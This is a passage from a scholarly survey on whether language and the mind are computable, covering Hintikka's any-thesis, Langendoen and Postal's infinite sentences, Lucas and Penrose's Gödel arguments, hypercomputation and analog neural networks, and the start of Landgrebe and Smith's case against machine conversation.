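| *I'll be greatly surprised if anyone can beat Chris* | One such person is enough to surprise me | It would take everybody to surprise me | Grammatical |
| *I know anything* | I know each thing | The same | Ungrammatical |
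| *John must pick any apple* | Each apple is one John must pick | The same | Ungrammatical |
| *If everyone loses, anyone loses* | If everyone loses, each person loses | The same | Ungrammatical |

The position of *any* relative to *if* matters because moving a universal quantifier out of the first half of a conditional changes the meaning. Let L(x) mean that x loses, and let P be some other statement. *If anyone loses, P* means ∀x(L(x) → P), so one loser is enough for P. *If everyone loses, P* means (∀xL(x)) → P, which is weaker because it guarantees P only when everyone loses. When the quantifier belongs to the second half of the conditional, moving it makes no difference, because P → ∀xL(x) and ∀x(P → L(x)) are equivalent.

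Hintikka has a good example of how far the effect of *if* reaches. After *if*, *any* naturally suggests that one is enough. It therefore matters in the apparent truism that "Any businessman can become a millionaire" is true if any businessman can become one, because one such businessman would not make the quoted sentence true.

### From the thesis to an unlistable language

The thesis makes grammar depend on whether two sentences mean the same, and no algorithm can answer that question in general. To see why the grammatical sentences could not then be listed, take any sentence F of first-order logic and express it in English without using *any* and without mentioning Chris or matches. Then form the sentence

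*Either F, or Chris didn't win any match*

and compare it with the version that has *every match* instead. If x ranges over matches and W(x) means that Chris won x, the two versions are

F ∨ ∀x¬W(x) and F ∨ ¬∀xW(x).

The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose F is a logical truth, so that it holds under every interpretation. Then both versions are true under every interpretation too. They are equivalent, so by the thesis the version with *any* is ungrammatical.
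2. Suppose F is not a logical truth. Then some possible situation makes it false. Since F doesn't mention Chris or matches, we can add to this situation that Chris won some matches and lost others. The version with *any* is now false and the version with *every* is true. They differ in meaning, so the version with *any* is grammatical.
3. The version with *any* is therefore grammatical exactly when F is not a logical truth.
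4. Suppose a Turing machine could list all the grammatical sentences of English. Another machine could watch this list for sentences of the form above and print the F from each. It would thereby list every first-order sentence that is not a logical truth.
5. A machine can also list the logical truths of first-order logic. With both lists, it could decide whether any given F is a logical truth, but first-order logic is undecidable. So no Turing machine can list the grammatical sentences of English.

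If the any-thesis is true and English can express all of first-order logic, every generative grammar of English either omits some grammatical sentences or includes some ungrammatical ones. This conclusion goes further than Matthews, who doubted only that English is decidable.

Hintikka later conceded that his premises were open to doubt. The derivation above works only if the thesis holds without exception and "the same meaning" covers any two sentences that are true in the same possible situations, however different their content. With *every villager is a villager* as F, the test sentence becomes *Either every villager is a villager, or Chris didn't win any match*. Step 1 requires this sentence to be ungrammatical, but it seems grammatical, though strange. If F were a logical truth that is harder to prove, speakers would have to find a proof before they could tell that the test sentence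 was ungrammatical.

### Chomsky's reply and the counterexamples

In reply, Chomsky proposed in his 1980 book *Rules and Representations* that a rule concerning *any* excludes the bad sentences, and that this rule applies where the grammar maps a sentence's syntactic structure to a representation of its meaning. He did not challenge the doubtful premises.

Hintikka welcomed this as a change of position, since a reader of Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) would have expected syntax alone to exclude them. He also argued that a purely syntactic account would run into serious difficulty, because syntactic rules were supposed to work outwards from the innermost clause without looking ahead, but *any* interacts with words outside its own clause. In his example *Jean doesn't believe that Chris can win any match*, it interacts with *doesn't*.

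Hintikka may be right about where the rule belongs, but that isn't enough to support the argument about listing. A rule can use representations of meaning without requiring a test of whether they are equivalent. In the test sentence with Chris, the quantifier stands outside the negation when the word is *any* and inside it when the word is *every*. A machine can detect this difference by inspecting the two formulas, whatever F is. If the grammar requires only this visible difference in scope, the test sentence is grammatical for every F, so step 1 is false and the argument fails.

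Linebarger (1987) argues for roughly this kind of requirement in *Negative Polarity and Grammatical Representation*. Negative polarity items are words such as *any* and *ever* that usually need a negative or similar context. She holds that the grammatical condition on them uses information about the scope of quantifiers but not about truth-conditional meaning. She also holds that speakers apply this condition quite freely to suggest something negative.

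The thesis also seems to get some sentences wrong. Van der Auwera (2024), in *Any and its 'free choice'*, cites *Any owl hunts mice* as an example of the "free choice" use of *any*, which occurs mainly with modal verbs and in general statements. *Every owl hunts mice* means nearly the same, so under the thesis the *any* sentence should be ungrammatical or at least doubtful, but it is neither. Hintikka had a possible defence. According to a 2012 Academic Logbook blog post about his paper, he suggested that when we talk about the future or imagined situations, the individuals in question can vary from one possible situation to another. *Any* and *every* could then differ in a sentence such as *I would go anywhere*. Extending this defence to the owl sentence would mean treating a plain generalisation about owls as a statement about possible owls.

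Examples of *any* in plain statements of fact are harder to explain away. Duffley and Larrivee (2015) find that *any* can occur in such statements when the speaker stresses that the choice is indiscriminate, for instance with *just*. They conclude that a constraint on scope can't account for polarity items by itself and that the meaning of the individual word matters too. This also counts against the simplest version of the scope rule, but a more complicated rule might still be computable. The any-thesis is less flexible, because Hintikka's conclusion requires *any* to be ungrammatical in every case where the two versions are equivalent. A few kinds of exception could be enough to refute step 1.

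Asking speakers is unlikely to settle the matter, because Hintikka distrusted their answers. He wrote of their "more or less confused uneducated intuitions" and preferred a general, consistent set of rules of interpretation. He marked *Mary hopes that Jane will win any match* as ungrammatical, yet he accepted a sentence about townsmen who each admire a friend and villagers who each envy a cousin. It ends with *who have met each other*, where *who* refers to the friend and the cousin together. The blog post fairly objects that this method injects the theory into the data. Linguists do sometimes overrule a speaker's first reaction, as with garden-path sentences, but they can usually get the speaker to see the intended structure. Nobody has an independent way to show a speaker that the sentence about the villagers and Chris is ungrammatical.

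### Sentences of infinite length

Langendoen and Postal's *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984) questions a much more basic assumption, that every sentence is finite. In 1957 Chomsky had defined a sentence as a finite sequence of phonemes or letters, and other generative linguists had followed him.

Their case begins with a 1966 argument by the philosopher Jerrold Katz, which Lapointe (1986) reconstructs in a review of the book. Suppose one grammar of English limits sentences to fewer than k words, and a second has the same rules except that its limit is k + m. The second grammar generates some sentences that the first does not, but these obey all of the first grammar's structural rules and break only its length limit. The limit marks no linguistic difference, so it is arbitrary. Generative linguists already accepted this conclusion for any finite k.

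Langendoen and Postal apply the same reasoning to the requirement that sentences be finite. Their example starts with *Babar is happy, and I know that Babar is happy*. Each further clause repeats the one before with another *I know that* in front, and the sequence never ends. Each clause obeys the rules of English, as does each use of *and* to join them. Langendoen and Postal conclude that only an arbitrary limit on length could exclude the result, and that linguists should drop that limit under Occam's razor, the advice not to complicate a theory needlessly. They say the same of limits at larger infinite sizes.

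They then adopt a closure principle. For any set of two or more sentences in a language, the language also contains a sentence that joins them all with a word such as *and*. They fix the order of the parts so that each set has only one such conjunction.

Let S₀ be the infinite set of these clauses, taken as separate sentences. By the closure principle, English has a conjunction for every subset of S₀ with at least two members. Adding all these conjunctions to S₀ gives a new set, S₁.

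Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose each member of a set is matched with a subset, and no subset is left out. The members that don't belong to their matched subsets form a subset too, so some member must be matched with it. That member belongs to this subset if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction. So S₁ is larger than S₀, and it has as many sentences as there are real numbers. Applying the closure principle to S₁ gives a still larger set, S₂, and the process never ends.

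The proof of the general theorem follows the same pattern. Suppose that all the sentences of a language form a set, L. By the closure principle, L contains a different conjunction for every subset of L with two or more members. L would then have at least as many members as subsets, which Cantor's theorem rules out. The sentences therefore don't form a set. Set theorists call such a collection, like the collection of all sets, a proper class. Langendoen and Postal call it a "megacollection".

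A Turing machine prints finite strings one after another. It could never finish printing even the sentence about Babar, and S₁ already has too many sentences to list. Langendoen and Postal concluded that no human language has a generative grammar, and named 27 approaches to syntax that they considered mistaken in assuming one. They preferred grammars that state the conditions a sentence must meet instead of constructing sentences step by step, such as the arc-pair grammar Postal had developed with David Johnson.

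Even if all this is right, the finite sentences of English, which are the only ones people could conceivably say, could still be a decidable set inside the larger collection.

### Hart's diagnosis

The proof depends on the claim that every set of sentences, however large, has a conjunction. In *A critique of The Vastness of Natural Languages by Langendoen and Postal*, the set theorist Hart (2021) examines how Langendoen and Postal reach this claim. Most of the paper concerns the mathematics.

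Langendoen and Postal start with some conjunction W. They say that because the size of conjunctions is unrestricted, W can have any number of parts, finite or infinite, including as many as there are sentences in the set they want to join. Hart objects that dropping a limit is not the same as asserting that things beyond it exist. Some of the usual axioms of set theory, taken by themselves, impose no limit on size, yet they hold in a universe containing only the empty set. Likewise, the rules of English may not rule out infinite sentences even if none exist.

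The missing step can't just be added, because it already contains the conclusion. If there are conjunctions of every infinite size, there are at least as many conjunctions as sizes, and there are too many sizes to form a set. On Hart's reading, the theorem amounts to the tautology that languages are megacollections if one assumes that they are.

He also finds smaller faults. To show that W joins the right sentences, Langendoen and Postal argue only that its parts can be paired one to one with the sentences in the set. By this standard, *Tom and Jerry* would be the conjunction of Laurel and Hardy. They order the parts from shortest to longest and say to "assume some arbitrary order" for parts of equal length. But the infinite sentences in S₁ all have the same length, and at the next stage, without the axiom of choice, there may be no way to put the sentences in a line. The axiom guarantees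 that certain selections exist without specifying how to make them. The grammar of English would then depend on orderings that nobody can specify.

Hart accepts the step from the closure principle to the conclusion. One could therefore keep the theorem by taking it as an axiom that all these sentences exist, and he thinks the book is best read as a long argument for doing so. Whether linguists should adopt the axiom is mostly a question about linguistics.

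### The linguists' objections

Lapointe argues for keeping the requirement that sentences be finite. When several theories fit the known facts, he says, an empirical science should prefer the one that most restricts what the world can be like, because future evidence can refute it more easily. There is no evidence that infinite sentences exist, and grammars that build only finite sentences are far more restrictive than grammars that merely state conditions on sentences. The finiteness requirement is therefore a useful part of the theory, and Occam's razor gives no reason to remove it.

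Langendoen and Postal could answer that linguistics is not an empirical science in this sense. They follow Katz in holding that languages are abstract objects, like numbers, and that linguistics is a branch of mathematics. Lapointe admits that his objection would then lose its force, but he asks why mathematicians should care about the facts linguists study. For example, English requires a reflexive pronoun such as *himself* to have its antecedent in the same clause, but mathematicians could study a language without that rule just as well. Linguists include the rule in a grammar of English only because speakers' judgements support it, and no speaker's judgements support infinite sentences.

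McCawley (1987) doubts that the examples obey the rules of English. A speaker must put *and* before the last item in a list and lower the voice on the last stressed word of a sentence, but an endless list has no last item and no last word. He adds that *I think that you think that I think …* never states what anybody thinks. These points exclude the sentence about Babar as it stands, though not every infinite sentence. Moving *Babar is happy* to the end, after all the other clauses, would give the list a last item while keeping it infinite. McCawley also notes that the rule about *and* would not exclude endless lists in Chinese, which doesn't require a conjunction before the last item.

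McCawley's more general criticism is that infinite sentences add nothing to the study of language. Every infinite construction in the book extends a pattern that already appears in finite sentences, and Langendoen and Postal conjecture that an account of the finite sentences will also cover the infinite ones. McCawley concludes that linguists can safely ignore infinite sentences, because anyone who later wants them can remove the limit on length.

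He also denies that a language is just a collection of sentences, since sentences belong to a language only relative to contexts and interpretations. In *Meanings via Syntactic Structures*, Pietroski defends the related view that acquiring English or Japanese means acquiring a special kind of procedure. A theory of that procedure need not begin with the size of a collection of sentences.

Postal (2009), in *The Incoherence of Chomsky's 'Biolinguistic' Ontology*, attacks Chomsky's version of this idea, that a language is a state of the brain. He argues that whatever a brain produces is physical and takes time and energy, so a brain can't produce infinitely many sentences. Some of Chomsky's supporters replied privately that the brain embodies rules that would generate infinitely many sentences if it had unlimited resources. Postal answers that nothing physical is a rule, and that a brain can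 at most encode one, under some interpretation. He infers that languages must be abstract. But the set of all finite English sentences is as abstract as any megacollection, so this conclusion doesn't settle whether English is that set or a megacollection.

One argument in the 1984 book survives these objections. Linguists had often reasoned that because speakers have finite minds, they must have a generative grammar in their heads. Langendoen and Postal reply that a speaker's knowledge could consist of conditions on sentences rather than rules for constructing them, with separate computational mechanisms applying those conditions when the speaker talks or listens. Lapointe calls this perhaps the most solid demonstration in the book. It shows that speakers could process each finite sentence by computation even if the grammar they know is not a device for listing sentences, though it doesn't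 show that anyone's knowledge takes this form.

| Argument | What it assumes | What would follow | Where it fails or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Ritchie | Transformational grammar in its 1965 form, with recoverable deletions | Some grammars of this kind generate undecidable languages | It stands as a theorem about the formalism, and English may still be decidable |
| Hintikka | *Any* is grammatical only where *every* would differ in meaning, and English can express all of first-order logic | No Turing machine can list the grammatical sentences of English | The thesis has apparent counterexamples, and a rule about scope would not have to test for equivalence |
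| Langendoen and Postal | Every set of sentences, however large, has a conjunction in the language | The sentences are too numerous to form a set, so no grammar can generate them all | The assumption already contains the conclusion, and the finite sentences may still be decidable |

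## Gödel's theorem and machines stronger than Turing's

Hintikka, Langendoen and Postal looked for something uncomputable in the sentences of a language, while other critics look for it in the speaker. If people can think what no Turing machine can compute, then what they say may be uncomputable too, however simple their grammar is. The best-known arguments that people can think such things come from the Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who both rely on a theorem that Gödel published in 1931. Others hold that the brain does compute, but is more powerful than a Turing machine.

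### The first incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a machine to check any proof, so a machine can also list everything the system proves. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic (the addition and multiplication of whole numbers) proves every true statement of arithmetic.

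Gödel numbered formulas and proofs, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G which means, in effect, that no number encodes a proof of G. If the system proves G, then some number encodes a proof of G. The system can prove this by calculation, so it also proves that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both, so if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

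The halting problem shows why such gaps must exist. If a system proved every truth of the form "this machine never halts on this input" and no falsehoods of that form, a Turing machine could list all the machine-input pairs that never halt, which is impossible.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine. His argument has five steps.

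1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements of arithmetic it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. The mind can therefore do something that this machine can't, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
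5. The same is true of any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model.

Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat them all, because someone who thinks the mind is a machine must eventually name one machine and keep to that choice. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help the mechanist, since the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences by rule has one, because the rule is part of its program.

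These replies are good, and the weak point is step 3. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if the system is consistent, so to assert G outright, one must first know that the system is consistent.

### Penrose's arguments

Penrose gave a similar argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. He reasoned that if mathematicians used algorithms, the algorithms would all have to be equivalent, because mathematicians can convince one another, and that by Gödel's theorem they could not know this common algorithm to be valid. But mathematicians accept only steps they can see to be valid, so he concluded that they don't use an algorithm at all.

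In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose restated the case in terms of whether computations halt. Let C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on be all the computations that take one number as input.

1. Suppose that a procedure A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given the numbers q and n, A halts only if C_q never halts on n.
2. Suppose also that mathematicians know that A is sound, so that it never gives a wrong verdict.
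3. If both of A's inputs are the same number n, A is a computation on one number, so it is somewhere on the list. Call it C_k.
4. Now give A the number k twice. This is the same computation as C_k running on k. If it halted, then by step 1 it would never halt, so it doesn't halt.
5. Mathematicians who follow this reasoning know that C_k never halts on k, but A can't establish it. So A did not capture all their methods.

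This rules out only an algorithm that mathematicians could know to be sound. They might be using a sound algorithm without knowing it, or an unsound one. Penrose uses a second argument in the same book, about a single mathematician, to try to close this gap. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds it the more interesting of the two, although most readers overlooked it.

1. Suppose that she is F, meaning that the formal system F captures everything she can establish.
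2. She knows that her own methods are sound. If she is F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F plus the statement that she is F.
3. So, on the supposition that she is F, she can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ contains all her methods and also the supposition, so it can prove the same thing. But no sound system proves its own Gödel sentence.
5. She is therefore not F, whatever system F may be.

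She no longer has to examine F and check that it is sound, because she relies on her confidence in herself.

### Whether anyone can know that her own reasoning is sound

Putnam gave the standard reply to the simpler arguments in 1960, in the paper that compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine. For an arbitrary system, a person can prove only that if the system is consistent, its sentence G is true. The system can prove this conditional too. A person does better than the system only if she can also prove that it is consistent, and she probably can't do that for a system complicated enough to model a mathematician.

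In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from Lucas's premises, that either no Turing machine matches what a mathematician can prove, or one does and she can't find out which. People may be machines that can't fully know their own programs, a possibility that is easy to accept because nobody knows a mathematician's program anyway.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, so Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are mistakes and not policies. Someone who notices that she has contradicted herself withdraws one of the statements, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This describes people fairly, but it shows only that they try to be consistent. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which he calls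 deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. He concludes that we must assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible, but we can accept this without knowing that the assumption is true.

A machine can also correct itself. *Turing's Titanic Machine* quotes Turing's remark in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". For example, a machine could first answer "never halts" for every pair, then change its answer if the computation halts. It would make at most one change per pair, and its final answer would always be right, even though the halting problem is undecidable, but it would not indicate when an answer was final.

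Lucas considers machines that provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop them if they lead to trouble, and he replies that Gödel's method applies to any rule for generating axioms. But the method works only if a machine can list the axioms, and no machine can list the pairs about which this machine never changes its answer. Lucas could still construct a sentence meaning that the machine never permanently accepts that very sentence. But to know that the sentence is true, he would have to know that everything the machine permanently accepts is true, which he has no way to know.

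Chalmers traced a different problem in Penrose's second argument to its claim that the mathematician knows her own methods are sound. This claim leads to a contradiction when she considers the sentence "She can never establish this sentence". If she established it, it would be true, because her methods are sound, and so she could not establish it. She therefore can't establish it, which makes the sentence true. But if she knows that her methods are sound, she can follow this reasoning herself and so establish the sentence. The contradiction arises without assuming that she is a machine, so it gives no reason to reject that assumption in particular.

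The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). He found technical errors in its logic, though correcting them would not have rescued the main argument. He was skeptical of computational models of the mind, and he doubted that mathematicians work like machines that list theorems. He thought they find proofs through hunches and experience, and turn them into orderly deductions afterwards. But as he knew, a Turing machine might still list the same results, so this view of how mathematicians work can't replace the argument from Gödel.

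### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel did not think that his theorem refuted mechanism. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski follows leading logicians, including Gödel, in rejecting the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the mind can't be mechanised or there are absolutely undecidable sentences, which no human mathematician could ever prove or refute.

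Given unlimited time and no mistakes, people could establish a certain set of arithmetical truths. If no machine can list exactly those truths, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, then by Gödel's first theorem its list omits some truth of arithmetic. People can't prove that truth, because it is not on the list, and they can't refute it, because it is true.

Gödel believed the first alternative, and he told the logician Hao Wang that solving certain paradoxes about concepts such as provability might yield a clear proof of it. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructs a formal system, DTK, with the broad notions of truth and provability that Penrose's second argument requires. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument for the first alternative fails in that system. Nothing in mathematics currently favours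 one alternative over the other.

### From arithmetic to language

Even if Lucas were right, most of the claims about language would be unaffected. One program can check that G is a well-formed formula, and another can translate it into English, though at great length. Neither has to determine whether G is true. The grammar of English could be context-free, and interpretation could be a simple mapping from sentences to formulas, even if mathematical insight were beyond any machine.

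If the argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would weaken only the claim about what speakers say. A single sentence would not be enough evidence, because any machine can print "G is true". Speakers would have to be able to sort unlimited numbers of such sentences correctly, in a way no machine could match. This idealises speakers at least as much as the notion of competence does, since real people sort only finitely many sentences and a lookup table could reproduce their answers.

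To get from mathematicians to ordinary talk, one also needs a premise connecting the two. Penrose supplies one. He thinks that mathematical insight is an instance of understanding in general, and that mathematics is merely the subject where one can prove that understanding is not computation. If he is right, a person who understands a remark about the weather also does something uncomputable. But this is a hypothesis about psychology, and Gödel's theorem doesn't support it. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that no machine can model conversation, rely on the mathematics of complex systems instead.)

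### Machine proofs and mathematical insight

By 2026, AI programs were producing original proofs that proof-checking software such as Lean could verify line by line. Finding a new proof takes insight by any ordinary standard, so it is now hard to defend the hunch behind the formal argument, that a machine can follow rules but can't have a mathematical idea. Many people shared that hunch without ever studying the argument.

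These proofs don't affect Lucas's formal argument. Lean's logic is a formal system, so a Turing machine that tried every possible proof in turn would eventually find any of them. The programs' achievement is finding them in a reasonable time. If Lean's logic is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that no program can prove in Lean. Lucas had expected machines to outdo people at many tasks. He also said that a system that became complicated enough to have a mind of its own would no longer count as a machine. That exception doesn't cover these programs, because they run on ordinary computers and carry out rules and random choices of the kind he allowed machines to have.

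### Copeland's case for hypercomputation

In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland complains that both defenders and critics of the computational theory of mind overlook the possibility that the brain is a kind of computer that no Turing machine can imitate. The study of such machines is called hypercomputation.

In 1939 Turing described a machine stronger than his original ones. His oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine with an extra basic operation, the oracle, which returns the values of some uncomputable function. If the function is the halting function, the machine writes down a program and an input, consults the oracle, and goes into one of two states depending on whether the program halts on that input. Turing left open how an oracle might work, as he had earlier left open how his ordinary machines would be physically built.

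Copeland describes imaginary devices that store quantities of electric charge. One of them receives two charges, reverses the sign of one, adds them, and prints 1 if nothing is left and 0 otherwise. This tests whether two real numbers are exactly equal. No Turing machine can do this for every pair of computable numbers, because two numbers that agree for a million digits may differ at the next one. Another device stores a single charge. The digits of its size are the values of the halting function, and the device reads them off as it needs them.

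He presents these devices as thought experiments and claims only that nothing we know rules out something similar in brains. This is true, because the Church-Turing thesis concerns people calculating with pencil and paper, and the physical hypothesis of Deutsch and Wolfram is unproved. But Martin Davis finds "the existence of any more general form of computation extremely doubtful", because ordinary computers have worked so well as all-purpose machines.

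Copeland also expects the objection that a brain has limited resources, so a lookup table could reproduce everything it does. He answers that the best account of such a brain might still be that it computes a Turing-uncomputable function, limited only by its resources. Linguists make the same idealisation when they credit a mortal speaker with a grammar for infinitely many sentences, but they have evidence for it, because the unbounded grammar is simpler than a list of the sentences people say. By contrast, any finite record of behaviour fits some computable function, and nobody has yet found a record that an uncomputable function describes more simply.

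### Networks with real-valued weights

The most detailed mathematical model of this kind revises the nets of 1943. In the networks of Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, a neuron's activity can be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. At each step the network calculates

xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here the x's are the activities of the neurons, the u's are inputs, and the a's, b's and c's are fixed weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises anything below 0 to 0, and lowers anything above 1 to 1. The number of neurons never changes.

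The power of such a network depends on its weights. With whole-number weights it is a finite automaton, like a McCulloch-Pitts net. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that networks with rational weights (ratios of whole numbers) can simulate every Turing machine, and that about 1,000 neurons are enough for a universal one. These networks need no separate tape, because the digits of a neuron's activity can serve as one. If 2 stands for one symbol and 7 for another, an activity of 0.277 holds three symbols. The network adds a symbol to the front by dividing by ten and adding 0.2 or 0.7, and removes it by multiplying by ten and subtracting 2 or 7. Two such neurons can hold the parts of the tape on either side of the scanned square.

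With arbitrary real weights the networks go further. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that for every set of strings there is a network that recognises it, even if no Turing machine can. A single irrational weight is enough. (It must be an uncomputable number if the set is undecidable. The square root of 2 would not do, because a Turing machine can calculate its digits.)

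A simplified version of their method shows where the extra power comes from. Number all the machine-and-input pairs. Let w be the decimal whose nth digit is 7 if the nth pair halts and 2 if it never does. Suppose that the first pair never halts, the next two do, and the fourth doesn't, so that w = 0.2772…. One neuron starts with the activity x = w, and the network repeats two calculations:

b = σ(2.5x − 0.75)

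new x = σ(10x − 2 − 5b)

The first gives exactly 0 if the leading digit is 2 and exactly 1 if it is 7. The second removes that digit and moves the others up.

| Pair | x | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2772… | 0 | Never halts |
| 2 | 0.772… | 1 | Halts |
| 3 | 0.72… | 1 | Halts |
| 4 | 0.2… | 0 | Never halts |

With a few more neurons to count the steps, the network can answer the question for any pair, and so it solves the halting problem. But it only looks up answers that were in w from the start, just as the earlier machine looked up short English sentences in a stored list, except that this list is infinite. The same method would work for English even if Hintikka were right that no Turing machine can list its sentences.

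The example also shows why the networks can be slow. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, so the answer for a string of that length may be about 2ⁿ digits along. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that most sets of strings require exponential time. When limited to polynomial time, the networks are still more powerful than Turing machines, but they cannot recognise every set of strings.

### Noise and precision

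Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies any error in x by ten. If w is off by one millionth, the error after six removals is as large as the range from 0 to 1, and the later answers are useless. A thousand answers would require roughly a thousand correct digits of w, while the best measurements in physics reach fewer than twenty. At any fixed precision, a network has only finitely many distinguishable states, so it is again a finite automaton.

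*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) reasonably points out that a Turing machine with a limited tape is also only a finite automaton, so a theory can leave precision unlimited too. But unlimited precision is harder to justify than unlimited tape. A Turing machine starts with a finite input and uses more tape as needed, and its rules determine every symbol it writes. The network needs all the digits of w to be correct before it starts, and no procedure could have produced them.

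In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, even arbitrarily small noise reduces analog neural networks to finite automata, whatever their real-valued weights and however long they run. The result also covers networks of spiking neurons. Sontag himself, with Maass, then proved a stronger result in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, assuming noise that follows a bell curve, so that a large disturbance is always possible, though it may be very unlikely. Under this noise, a network with feedback loops can't reliably tell whether a string begins with 0, because over a long enough string the noise wipes out every trace of the first symbol. It can still tell whether a string ends with 0. The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, over which any real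 memory would eventually fail, so it doesn't conflict with people's ability to remember how a sentence began.

Chalmers raised the objection from noise in a 1996 book, arguing that beyond some level of precision, background noise drowns out everything. Copeland replies that precision might always be finite without having a fixed upper limit. A different Turing machine could then simulate the system at each level of precision, with no method for finding the right machine as the level rises. The logic is correct, but it applies to the brain only if the brain's noise can fall below any given level, and neurons show no sign of that. Siegelmann and Sontag themselves conceded that their work may be irrelevant to cognition, because neurons are often considered low-precision devices.

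Nature may well contain uncomputable sequences. *Turing's Titanic Machine* mentions a result by Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil that quantum randomness, under reasonable assumptions, is uncomputable. A speaker whose choice of words depended on random quantum events might produce a sequence that no Turing machine could print. But random digits are not the answers to any particular question, and a Turing machine could still compute the probability of each word choice if those probabilities were computable.

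### Penrose's physics

Penrose wants a physical process that is neither computable nor merely random. Ordinary quantum theory doesn't provide one, since quantum computers, on the standard model, compute only what Turing machines can. He therefore proposes a change to the theory. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states until it settles into one of them. He thinks gravity causes it to settle, in a way no algorithm can predict. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, including neurons.

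Most physicists and neuroscientists remain unconvinced. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such combinations of states would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules, far too short to affect a neuron's firing, although Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for the faint radiation that gravitational collapse should cause, and their 2021 results ruled out the simplest version of the theory but not more complicated ones. Even if one of those proved correct, the collapse would also have to be uncomputable, for which there is no experimental evidence, and the brain would have to use it when people think or speak.

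## The argument that conversation cannot be modelled

A critic can accept that grammar is decidable and that neurons do nothing exotic, and still think that no computer could hold a conversation. People adapt what they say to the listener, the occasion and what has just happened, and no set of rules seems to cover all of that. Turing answered an early version of this objection in 1950. The most detailed recent version comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith.

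### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing called the objection the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write rules for what to do in every possible situation. Drivers might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn on both lights at once. People who lived by a complete set of rules would be machines, the argument goes, but there is no such set, so people are not machines.

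Turing pointed out that this is a fallacy, since something could be a machine without living by rules of that kind. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", which a person can know and obey, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may lack complete rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour. Observation could not easily rule out such laws either. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next.

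The Manchester program is a good reply to anyone who infers from people's unpredictability that they obey no laws. But it gives little reason for optimism to someone who has to write a program that talks, because the laws behind a speaker's remarks may be at least as hard to discover as that program's rules.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the objection in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. One of his examples is the request "Stay near me", which means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut on the moon. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but the program would also have to recognise which case applied. If that takes another rule, that rule needs interpreting too, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and skills, and can see what matters without consulting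 rules.

The regress is less of a threat than it looks, because it ends at a computer's most basic instructions, which the computer carries out without consulting rules about how to apply them. But Dreyfus was right about how much background a program would need. His main target was the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules as explicit symbols. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree that this kind of AI was bound to fail. They think Dreyfus's argument relies too heavily on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, and they offer a mathematical argument meant to cover every kind of software, including programs that learn. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, suggests that theirs is the book Dreyfus would have written if he had been Friedrich Hayek, the economist who doubted that central planning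 could work.

### Why dialogue looks erratic

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, began with conversation. They deny that a program could converse, except on narrow topics such as booking a haircut, whereas Searle, in his Chinese Room argument, grants that a program might converse but denies that it would understand.

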